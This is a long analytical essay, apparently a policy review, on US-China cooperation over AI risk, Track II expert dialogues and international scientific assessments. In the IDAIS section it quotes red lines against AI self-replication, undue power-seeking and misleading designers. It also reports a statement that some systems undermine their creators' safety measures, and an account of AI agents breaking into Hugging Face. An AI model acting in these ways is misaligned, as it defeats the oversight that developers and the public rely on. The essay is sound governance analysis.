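Agreement is thus strongest on ordinary product safety and weaker on the dangers that worry governments most. Even when both countries name the same danger, they may mean different things. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI treated chemical and biological risk as a question of how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. CAICT, the Chinese state institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a 2024 safety standard and removed the reference from a later draft.

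From this comparison Siddiqui and colleagues derive four recommendations:

- The two governments should discuss how to test models for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies should work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products.
- The industry coalition that develops labels for AI-generated content should involve Chinese companies.
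- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as compute thresholds, model registration and the use of AI to make other AI safer.

The first recommendation is in tension with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who consider evaluations one of the harder areas, although Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both papers. The two positions are compatible if officials discuss which capabilities to test for but don't share the test material.

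The list is now somewhat out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Chinese practice has changed too, as Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks show. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that talks would not necessarily do the most good on the subjects where the documents agree.

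### What former negotiators consider feasible

In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published a survey of seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks on AI safety. The former officials had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Both groups rated twelve possible subjects for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that the dialogue would make meaningful progress) and value (the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

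Four subjects ranked highest on feasibility and value combined: CBRN and explosives threats that current or near-future models could enable, biosecurity controls on models, risks specific to non-state actors, and renewed discussion of nuclear risk. Kimmel suggests starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

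Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about its prospects. The former officials rated only nuclear risk, on which the two governments had reached an understanding in 2024, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software above 50 per cent for feasibility. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

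The former officials' pessimism deserves some weight, since the survey asked about official talks and they have watched such talks fail. The unofficial participants may know the technology better, but they spend their time with counterparts who have chosen to attend. Kimmel recalls a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets online with the intent to help their own companies. It was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A subject is more promising if the parties can tell whether someone has kept a promise without guessing at motives.

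Kimmel's sample is very small. He drew it from his professional contacts and, for the unofficial group, also from referrals. If one former official had rated a subject 4 instead of 2, the former officials' average for that subject would have risen by almost 0.3 points, so small differences in rank mean little. The gap between the groups is harder to attribute to one unusual answer because it appears on nearly every subject, but different contacts might have produced a different gap. None of the former officials was Chinese, so the survey provides little evidence of what Beijing would accept. Kimmel also took some of the subjects from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, so the survey is not an independent check on their list.

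Fixing open-source software is a feasible subject for cooperation, but it is hard to work on jointly. Once a programmer publishes a repair, users in both the US and China can install it, but until then anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to attack them. The strongest tools for finding flaws are also American. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recall that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown vulnerabilities. The governments could agree on principles for reporting and repairing flaws, but they are much less likely to search for flaws together.

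### The case for starting with non-state actors

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Scott Bessent described the planned talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, Semafor reported. Kyle Chan had already argued for starting with this subject in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays Brookings published in February 2026. Terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack either country, and most leading models come from American or Chinese laboratories, so the two governments could protect themselves without settling their wider rivalry.

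Chan proposes common guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests models should refuse, so that attackers cannot switch to the more permissive country's models. He also wants the governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts and patterns of behaviour, and to set up an emergency channel. The channel would help if, for example, a criminal group attacked one country and made it look as if the other had done it.

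Two Chinese contributors to the collection support the idea but point out gaps in it. Qi Haotian notes that companies, researchers and open-source developers work across the line between state and non-state actors, so promises between governments will not cover everyone who matters. Zheng Lefeng adds that attackers could turn to less regulated countries, and wants any bilateral understanding to grow into a multilateral one.

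Open-weight models leave another gap because users can remove whatever safeguards the guidelines require. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss how to make such models more secure, but they warn against using the talks to press China to restrict them. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would also exclude chip controls and Chinese access to American models. That leaves AI help with cyberattacks and weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The countries would exchange methods, and each would then act for its own reasons, whether or not the other did. That avoids the temptation to cheat on a bargain, but it rules out any measure that a country would take only if its rival did the same.

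A more basic objection is that the United States and China face threats from each other as well as from terrorists. In the same Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon endorses Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough. He thinks efforts to stop illicit uses are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the technology against one another. He concludes that China and Taiwan need to find a lasting settlement, which is far beyond what an AI dialogue could deliver.

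*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, goes further and calls military AI the most tractable subject. The American and Chinese armed forces both want to avoid an unintended war. They could discuss, for instance, what should happen if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. CNAS considers AI misuse harder to discuss, partly because the two countries still distrust each other over COVID-19. That distrust affects biosecurity most, although Kimmel's respondents ranked biosecurity among the best subjects.

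In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026), Chan says that neither country is likely to accept binding limits on military AI, but that Xi may still want an official dialogue about it. Consistent with this view, Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though MacCarthy and Schonander note that this was not a formal agreement. It still shows that leaders can discuss their own forces, so talks that start with non-state actors need not be limited to them.

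Loss of control is another possible starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an April 2026 trip to Shanghai and Beijing that focused on it. The subject helpfully covers the two countries' own developers, and neither government wants an AI system it cannot stop. But techniques that make a model easier to control can also make it more useful, so experts would have to choose carefully which ones to share.

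### Biosecurity safeguards and joint cyber tests compared

Under one proposal, the American and Chinese governments would ask developers to make their models refuse to help produce dangerous pathogens, and officials would compare the kinds of request that models should refuse. Under another, the two countries' institutes would test each other's models on a common set of hacking tasks.

The safeguards would do little to advance AI, because training a model to refuse requests does not teach it new skills. The hacking tasks could advance it more, since a developer can use a good set of scored tasks to train a model as well as test it.

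The safeguards would also do little to help a rival catch up, but joint cyber tests would show the weaker side how to get the best performance from a model and how far behind it is. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) suggests that this knowledge would be in demand. One contributor reports that Chinese security contractors openly regret having no equivalent of Mythos, and that the company 360 has been exploring how to use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

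Sensitive information is a problem for both proposals. Specialists who spell out which laboratory steps a model must not explain could write a guide for attackers. Officials can avoid this by agreeing on broad categories and leaving the details to each country. A realistic hacking test is harder to make safe because it may draw on unpublished vulnerabilities or knowledge of real networks. The scores would also reveal each country's offensive capability.

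Cooperation can give a rival opportunities to do harm. A rival that knew exactly how a safeguard worked could look for ways around it, so each side would keep its methods private. Joint testers need access to the other side's models and perhaps its testing systems, which they could abuse. Bucknall and colleagues think serious abuse is unlikely to go completely unnoticed, but a government may not want to take the risk.

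The proposals differ mainly in what remains once each side withholds its secrets. Each country can still build its own biosecurity safeguards from a shared list of categories. The two sides cannot run a joint cyber test without sharing tasks, methods or scores, although the institutes could still study how to make tests in general more reliable. The governments' motives also differ by subject. Neither gains if a terrorist makes a pathogen, but both want better cyber tools for a possible conflict with each other.

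The contrast comes partly from comparing safeguards with tests. A joint test of whether models help people make pathogens would require much of the same secrecy as the hacking test. A shared rule that models should refuse to write malware for criminals would be relatively safe to discuss. Governments therefore need to screen the particular activity as well as the subject.

The safer proposal also has a drawback, because without joint tests each government has to check for itself whether the other's safeguards work. American testers can download and test most Chinese models. Chinese testers would find it harder to test American models, because the leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers and restrict access from China.

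## Running an unofficial dialogue between experts

Unofficial talks let experts discuss a sensitive subject before their governments are ready to, and the governments can disown the result. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in such talks with China, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability". The organisers have to find a partner abroad, raise money, choose the participants and decide what to publish. Three series of talks show how differently they can do this.

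| | Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS | International Dialogues on AI Safety | US-China digital economy dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveners | A Washington think tank and a Beijing university centre | The Safe AI Forum, with changing partners | The National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-US Green Fund |
| Subject | AI and national security | Extreme risks from AI | Chips, AI, wireless networks and trade |
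| Meetings | 14 by June 2026 | 5 by April 2026 | 8 by October 2025 |
| Participants | Mostly security experts and former officials | Mostly senior AI scientists | Former officials, academics and business people |
| Published result | A glossary and separate reports by each side | A signed statement | A joint text with recommendations |

### Finding a partner

Organisers should first check whether a suitable dialogue already exists, because there are now quite a few. According to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CISS held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation body in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes another US-China series, whose members met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official talks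 in Geneva. The total depends on whether one counts series or meetings, since the Brookings series alone has had fourteen meetings, and on whether one includes the digital economy series, which is only partly about AI. The three series in the table and the China–Europe talks add up to 31 meetings.

In July 2019, CISS ran a special session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua hosts. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian of CISS gave this account on a panel in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

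On the same panel, Chris Meserole, who helped to start the series at Brookings, explained why it has only two sides. He said that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons appeared first between the superpowers and were then taken up by other countries. A bilateral meeting also makes it easier to discuss military matters. The International Dialogues included scientists from Britain, Canada and Europe, as well as the United States and China, from the start. The wider group suits a subject on which the scientists want every government to act, but it would make it awkward to discuss Chinese and American targeting systems.

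The most common worry is the partner's ties to its own government. Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告*, a report on the European talks, says that the centre takes research commissions from China's foreign, science and finance ministries. Western researchers' doubts about state institutes such as CAICT therefore apply to CISS too, although a partner that officials ignore would be of little use. Edelman responds that the Brookings series rests on mutual interest and has never required mutual trust.

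Some Chinese participants depart from their country's usual position. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua, signed the statement of the fifth International Dialogue in London (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The signatories want governments and developers to delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities, especially if the models are open-weight. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Beijing is unlikely to welcome foreign pressure to restrict them. Yet Tsinghua published the whole statement in Chinese. Officials may have tolerated this because the statement isn't binding, so it is better evidence of the scientists' views than of the government's.

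### Paying for the meetings

Government funding would make a dialogue depend on the diplomatic relations it needs to outlast. Li, in China Focus, contrasts the AI dialogues with US-China cooperation on climate change, which relied on sponsorship from national leaders and shrank when they withdrew it. Private funding depends less on politics, but donors have their own aims. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, opened the 2025 Brookings panel by saying that his foundation pays for work on military AI under the slogan "no harm to citizens".

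The Berggruen Institute has been even closer to the results. It helped fund the Brookings talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). It also co-hosted the International Dialogue in Venice, and its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement the scientists issued there. Nothing suggests that she altered the conclusions. Still, a convener who wants readers to take a text as the scientists' own view would do better to thank the sponsor on the first page and leave it off the list of signatories.

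### Choosing participants

Brookings and CISS have kept largely the same teams across rounds. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) reports that nearly 40 people took part in the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. People who have met many times can skip the opening speeches, and they notice when a counterpart's position has shifted. But they can also become comfortable with one another and stop hearing from anyone who disagrees.

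The criticism that the same people keep meeting at the International Dialogues is fair for the core of the group, but a third of the signatories in Shanghai in 2025 were new. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories from the first four meetings. Six people signed all four statements: Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement.

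The series also overlap. Fu Ying, whom Brookings approached in 2019, signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Xiao belongs to the Brookings dialogue and was also a delegate to the digital economy dialogue. CISS is the Chinese partner of Brookings, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and the Carnegie Endowment. Agreement among several of these groups should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

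A commentator in China-US Focus, an online magazine, complains that foreign policy and military professionals dominate the dialogues on AI and that few technical experts or industry representatives attend. This describes the Brookings series reasonably well. It does not fit the International Dialogues, whose signatories have included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and a researcher at Anthropic. Nor does it fit the digital economy dialogue, whose delegates included officers of American and Chinese trade associations. But each series still favours some kinds of expertise over others. Scientists, for example, can explain why an AI system might deceive its operators, but few know how a defence ministry would react if one did.

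Another gap is the lack of serving officers. Retired officers and former defence officials are easy to find. Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation to the digital economy dialogue in 2025, is a retired admiral, and his Chinese counterparts included Hao Yeli, a retired major general. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side of the Brookings talks, was an under secretary of defence. They know how people in their institutions think, but their knowledge becomes outdated, and AI has changed military planning a good deal since most of them left. Serving officers have more current knowledge, but they are unlikely to speculate if they might have to explain every remark to a superior.

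Track 1.5 dialogues have the same drawback. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, in a series that began in 2023, met in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a report by China's state broadcaster, says Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part. It names the Asia Society among the American participants, but no American government body. If no US officials came, only the Chinese side had a direct link to its government. AI was also only one item on an agenda that included political trust and trade.

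### Confidentiality, influence and intelligence

Organisers must next decide what participants may repeat. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An off-the-record meeting is stricter, and usually nobody quotes the discussion at all. The National Committee combines off-the-record talks with a public text that names every delegate, so outsiders know who attended and what they agreed, but not how they reached agreement. Scientists at the International Dialogues sign a statement themselves, because their reputation gives it weight.

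Secrecy makes it easier for participants to admit doubt or suggest ideas their governments dislike, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the talks are worth the money. Brookings and CISS have dealt with this by meeting quietly in third countries and publishing only selected results. Meeting in a third country also keeps each side from suspecting that the other, as host, is listening, although no venue can guarantee privacy.

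American policymakers are likely to ask what a Chinese expert will learn from the dialogue. In a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest and Williams warn that participants could spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive capabilities. The International Dialogues show why this worries officials. A co-founder of StepFun signed the Shanghai statement alongside an Anthropic researcher, fourteen months before American agencies accused StepFun of distillation. But distillation means training one model on another's answers, so discussing published research on deception would do little to help with it.

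Participants also go to learn what the other country thinks, and some say so openly. Li argues in China Focus that Congress should regard the dialogues "as intelligence, not concession", because they are the main way American researchers follow Chinese thinking on AI governance. Chinese participants presumably learn just as much about the United States. This is mostly harmless, since a government that understands its rival's fears is less likely to misread it. Organisers need to keep the talk on intentions and rules, and stop the discussion when someone starts explaining an unpublished technique.

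### Setting the agenda

In the first years of the Brookings series, the experts tried to identify the risks of military AI, and discussed target selection, compliance with international law, training data and the safety of systems. They soon found that they were using the same words to mean different things. A joint working group then began the glossary, and work on it became a regular part of the agenda. The twelfth round, for example, opened with it.

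Discussing definitions gives people something to do together when relations are bad, and it can reveal a disagreement that broader debate hides. "It's about understanding why we define things differently", Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the working group, said on the 2025 Brookings panel, which China Daily reported. The delegates to the digital economy dialogue encountered the same problem. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, while American specialists who speak of "AI security" tend to be thinking of CBRN weapons, cyber operations and loss of control.

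The International Dialogues work much faster. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing technical and governance questions and turning the results into a statement, which they presented to officials on the second day. This timetable almost requires the organisers to circulate a draft beforehand. The timetable also gives participants a clear goal, but leaves them little time for unexpected questions.

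The two sides need to agree on the agenda before they arrive. Ryan Hass of Brookings blames poor preparation for the mismatch between the two delegations at the official talks in Geneva in 2024. Poor preparation does less harm in unofficial talks, but the experts there, too, may have only two days a year together.

### Using a scenario exercise

In a scenario exercise, organisers describe an invented crisis and ask participants what they would do at each stage. Suppose an AI system that protects a port's computer network malfunctions and shuts down ships' navigation, and the country affected suspects an attack. Participants have to say whom they would call, what evidence they would want and how long they would wait. Xiao warns in a collection of essays from CISS that system failures may increasingly look like hostile intent. An exercise makes that danger more concrete than a lecture does.

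Organisers can put participants in national or mixed teams. National teams show how each side would interpret the same facts, while mixed teams are better for working out a common procedure. Using real countries is more realistic but encourages people to recite official positions, so invented countries may be better for a group's first attempt. For nuclear weapons, Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, suggests a more systematic approach in which experts would divide weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision, then look for what AI could do wrong at each step.

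Participants give away more in an exercise than in an ordinary discussion. A former official who says her government would wait six hours before retaliating has told the other side something useful, whether or not it is true. Organisers can limit this by choosing an accident or a criminal attack as the scenario and keeping no record of individual answers.

### Drafting a joint text

Brookings and CISS avoid most arguments over wording by not requiring agreement on everything. Each side kept its own definitions in the glossary and has published its own reports on the project, so neither has to sign a sentence it dislikes. The drawback is that readers have to work out what the two sides agreed on.

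The International Dialogues take the opposite approach, and their statements are now long enough to compare. Nineteen people signed the first statement at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints it in full. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. AI systems that crossed defined red lines would have to be shut down at once, along with every copy. The signatories also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic safety research in the same proportion.

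The Beijing meeting drew up the red lines. The 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed at Ditchley, and Fu Ying. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
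- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce these limits, countries would register large training runs and open their markets only to countries whose rules passed an international audit. Neither the United States nor China had accepted anything like this from the other, so the signatories were endorsing much more than their governments had agreed to.

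In Venice in September 2024, the scientists focused on institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to create an international body to bring their safety authorities together. Its 31 signatories included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Under their proposals, developers of models above agreed capability thresholds would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the system is safe, which independent experts could check. The statement also called for global funds to support research on safety and verification.

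The meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Its 32 signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for mandatory testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Hinton, two people from CAICT, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the American Center for AI Safety.

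At the London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, scientists put AI misuse ahead of loss of control. They predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some of the hacking capabilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, agree on capability thresholds for testing and delayed release, and write these into a "legal compact". They also wanted security specialists to get early access to powerful models so that they could fix vulnerabilities first. Their requests on biology included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and filtering dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text.

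### Are the texts too vague?

A writer for the technology site Futurism found that the Venice statement offered many remedies but was vague about how the dangers would arise. The Beijing red lines are also vague. The one on power depends almost entirely on the word "unduly", which the statement does not define. Whether OpenAI's agents crossed the fourth line when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 depends on what counts as "equivalent harm", and nobody has the job of deciding that. The demand for money also weakened, from a third of research budgets in the Ditchley and Beijing statements to funds in the Venice statement that should grow to "a significant fraction" of research spending.

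The scientists would probably reply that a statement is a starting point, and the Beijing signatories promised to extend their list and asked for tests to make the lines usable. The London statement is some evidence of progress. Critics will be able to check its forecast by April 2027, though the word "certain" before "state-level cyberattack capabilities" leaves room for argument. Its measures on DNA and training data are specific enough for a ministry to start work on them. The group seems to write more precisely about misuse, where the techniques already exist, than about loss of control.

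The National Committee's dialogue produces a different kind of text, addressed to two governments and covering much more than safety. National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a meeting in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Its main recommendations on AI are that the two countries should:

- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
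- start bilateral talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work together even if the standards differ
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, shielded from disputes between the governments
- promote red lines for AI at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks
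- consider joint research on AI for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology.

The rest concerns chips, data, 6G networks and visas. The delegates proposed replacing broad chip controls with permits for uses unrelated to national security, and setting up a joint body to clarify export licence criteria. They also agreed that full decoupling of the two economies would be "unbearable". The Chinese side admitted that China could lose market share by restricting rare earths.

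Several American delegates came from business, which has its own reasons to want easier trade, so they may have supported the chip recommendations without being persuaded by anyone. Critics of such talks could still call the recommendations Chinese influence, since Beijing has long wanted looser chip controls. The more practical problem is that a US official who favours those controls may stop reading at the recommendations and miss the proposals on loss of control of AI. A convener who cares most about safety should probably put those proposals in a separate document. The delegates themselves suggested a separate discussion on AI, although they wanted it to centre on commercial uses.

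Drafting also takes a long time. The conveners evidently kept writing for weeks after the delegates went home, because the text is dated October 2025 but mentions a levy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which President Trump did not allow until December.

### Briefing officials

Edelman says that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and depend on outsiders to find promising ideas. Experts can brief officials together or brief their own governments separately. A joint briefing shows officials that foreign specialists agree. In a separate briefing, experts can speak more frankly about where the other side hesitated, but nobody checks whether their account is accurate.

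The International Dialogues favour joint briefings. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the co-organiser FAR AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been politeness. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai, where the organisers had scheduled the dialogue just before the World AI Conference. They also briefed policymakers in Venice. The organisers' accounts of these meetings don't mention a similar session with serving American officials, so American members of the group may have to brief them separately. The enthusiasm in Beijing doesn't show whether any of the briefings changed policy.

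### Keeping a series alive

The experts in the Brookings series met by video during the pandemic and in third countries again afterwards. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024), and held five more in the next two years or so. Video is also useful in a political crisis, because nobody has to apply for a visa or be photographed arriving. On 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Chinese and American experts held an online dialogue whose topics included AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025).

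Small meetings can keep people in touch between the large ones. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI and discuss international coordination, according to China Focus. The same month, Heide took a delegation to see Yao and his colleagues at Tsinghua. Such meetings cost far less than a gathering of Turing Award winners, and participants can disagree without spoiling a public statement. They also let organisers test a subject before the next large dialogue, which in this case was weeks away.

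A dialogue can last for years without succeeding. Xiao said in 2025 that the Brookings series had met its original aims of communication and understanding, but that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". Hass describes the progress as jagged, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. This is plausible, but a convener could use the same explanation to excuse a lack of results indefinitely.

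A dialogue series may have run its course when participants repeat what their governments have just published, reissue last year's recommendations without asking why nobody acted on them, or stop attracting new people. Direct talks between officials can be another sign, because they weaken the claim in the 2025 consensus agreement that unofficial talks were often the "only functioning venue" for such exchanges. Since the US and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an official AI dialogue, the experts have needed to offer something officials cannot, such as technical detail or ideas too early for a minister to endorse.

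A fixed deadline for results would be a crude way to decide whether to continue a dialogue. Brookings and CISS published their glossary in August 2024, nearly five years after they first met, so a rule to stop after two years without publishing would have ended the series before it produced anything. After each round, conveners could instead ask participants what they learned that they could not have read, and consider stopping if several rounds in a row bring no good answer.

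## Writing a scientific assessment that many countries accept

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts write for governments. The experts describe what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree. They leave the policy to officials, whereas scientists who sign a statement, like the one from Beijing on red lines, tell governments what to do.

Negotiators especially need such a text when they distrust each other's experts. Suppose an American official warns that open-weight models could soon help a terrorist make a pathogen. A Chinese official who sees chip controls as an attempt to contain China may take the warning as a pretext for restricting Chinese models. The warning is harder to dismiss if Chinese scientists helped write it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) argues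 more generally that states with different views of risk can cooperate more easily if they start from a common understanding. But shared facts do not remove conflicting interests, and an assessment could also persuade both sides that a danger is too small to justify restraint.

Three groups now write assessments of AI for international readers. People often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988.

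| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Over 30 experts under a chair whom Britain commissioned | Writing coordinators and a 14-member steering committee | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | Scientists whom the panel's elected bureau selects, mostly from governments' nominees |
| Reviewers | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society | Conference participants | The members, who may consult outsiders | Experts and governments |
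| Can governments change the text? | No, but their nominees comment | No, but officials comment as participants | No | Yes, they approve the summary line by line |
| Disagreement | Writers describe it | Writers keep to points of broad consensus | Writers describe it, and members need not endorse every point | Writers grade their confidence in each finding |
| Frequency | About once a year, with updates in between | Once a year so far | Once a year, with briefs when needed | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between |

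### Mandates and government backing

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out in February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi.

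Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to the panel that advised on the second edition. Backing the report meant only nominating experts, since a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments. China is among the 29 countries but the United States is not, although the first edition named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general.

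American experts still took part. The writers include researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, and the reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. China's government, by contrast, nominated an adviser, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers, but none of the 18 industry reviewers is a Chinese company. The writers therefore had less help from the people who build Chinese models.

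The Singapore Consensus does not depend on governments' backing, which may explain why more Chinese companies took part. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first conference, on 26 April 2025, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second, on 18–19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. In the new edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the state institute CAICT, as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions. The list of contributors includes the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, but not the American one.

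### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the most diplomacy to set up. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on its terms. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that a June 2025 draft added a limit of two members per nationality, a ban on UN employees and a clause restricting the resolution to non-military AI. Excluding military AI may have made agreement easier, but it leaves negotiators without the panel's help on military escalation.

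The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

The United States had let the resolution pass, but it demanded a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). She also said the selection lacked transparency and warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of what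 it described as his links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China voted in favour and, according to the UN record of the meeting, asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

Lovelace's first objection is weak, because the panel has no power to set rules and, under its mandate, must not prescribe policy. Her worry about influence is more reasonable, but the panel's membership gives it little support. The two American and two Chinese members hold a tenth of the seats, while their countries have 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to an estimate that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites. This distribution of seats gives countries with little computing power a voice. But the panel says that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models,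 so it may have to rely heavily on companies and institutes in the few that have it.

### Control of the text

Subject specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a consolidated draft. The writers have full discretion over the content, so a government can argue against a sentence or withhold its support, but it cannot delete the sentence.

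The Singapore writers start from existing lists of research priorities and the International AI Safety Report. They send a draft to the steering committee and all participants, and revise it over several rounds. Officials can comment on the same terms as everyone else.

Members of the UN panel draft and review their own text, and the UN does not have to approve the findings. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the first report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* for leaving open how the panel secures its independence. They argue that without independence, the panel is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups in the field.

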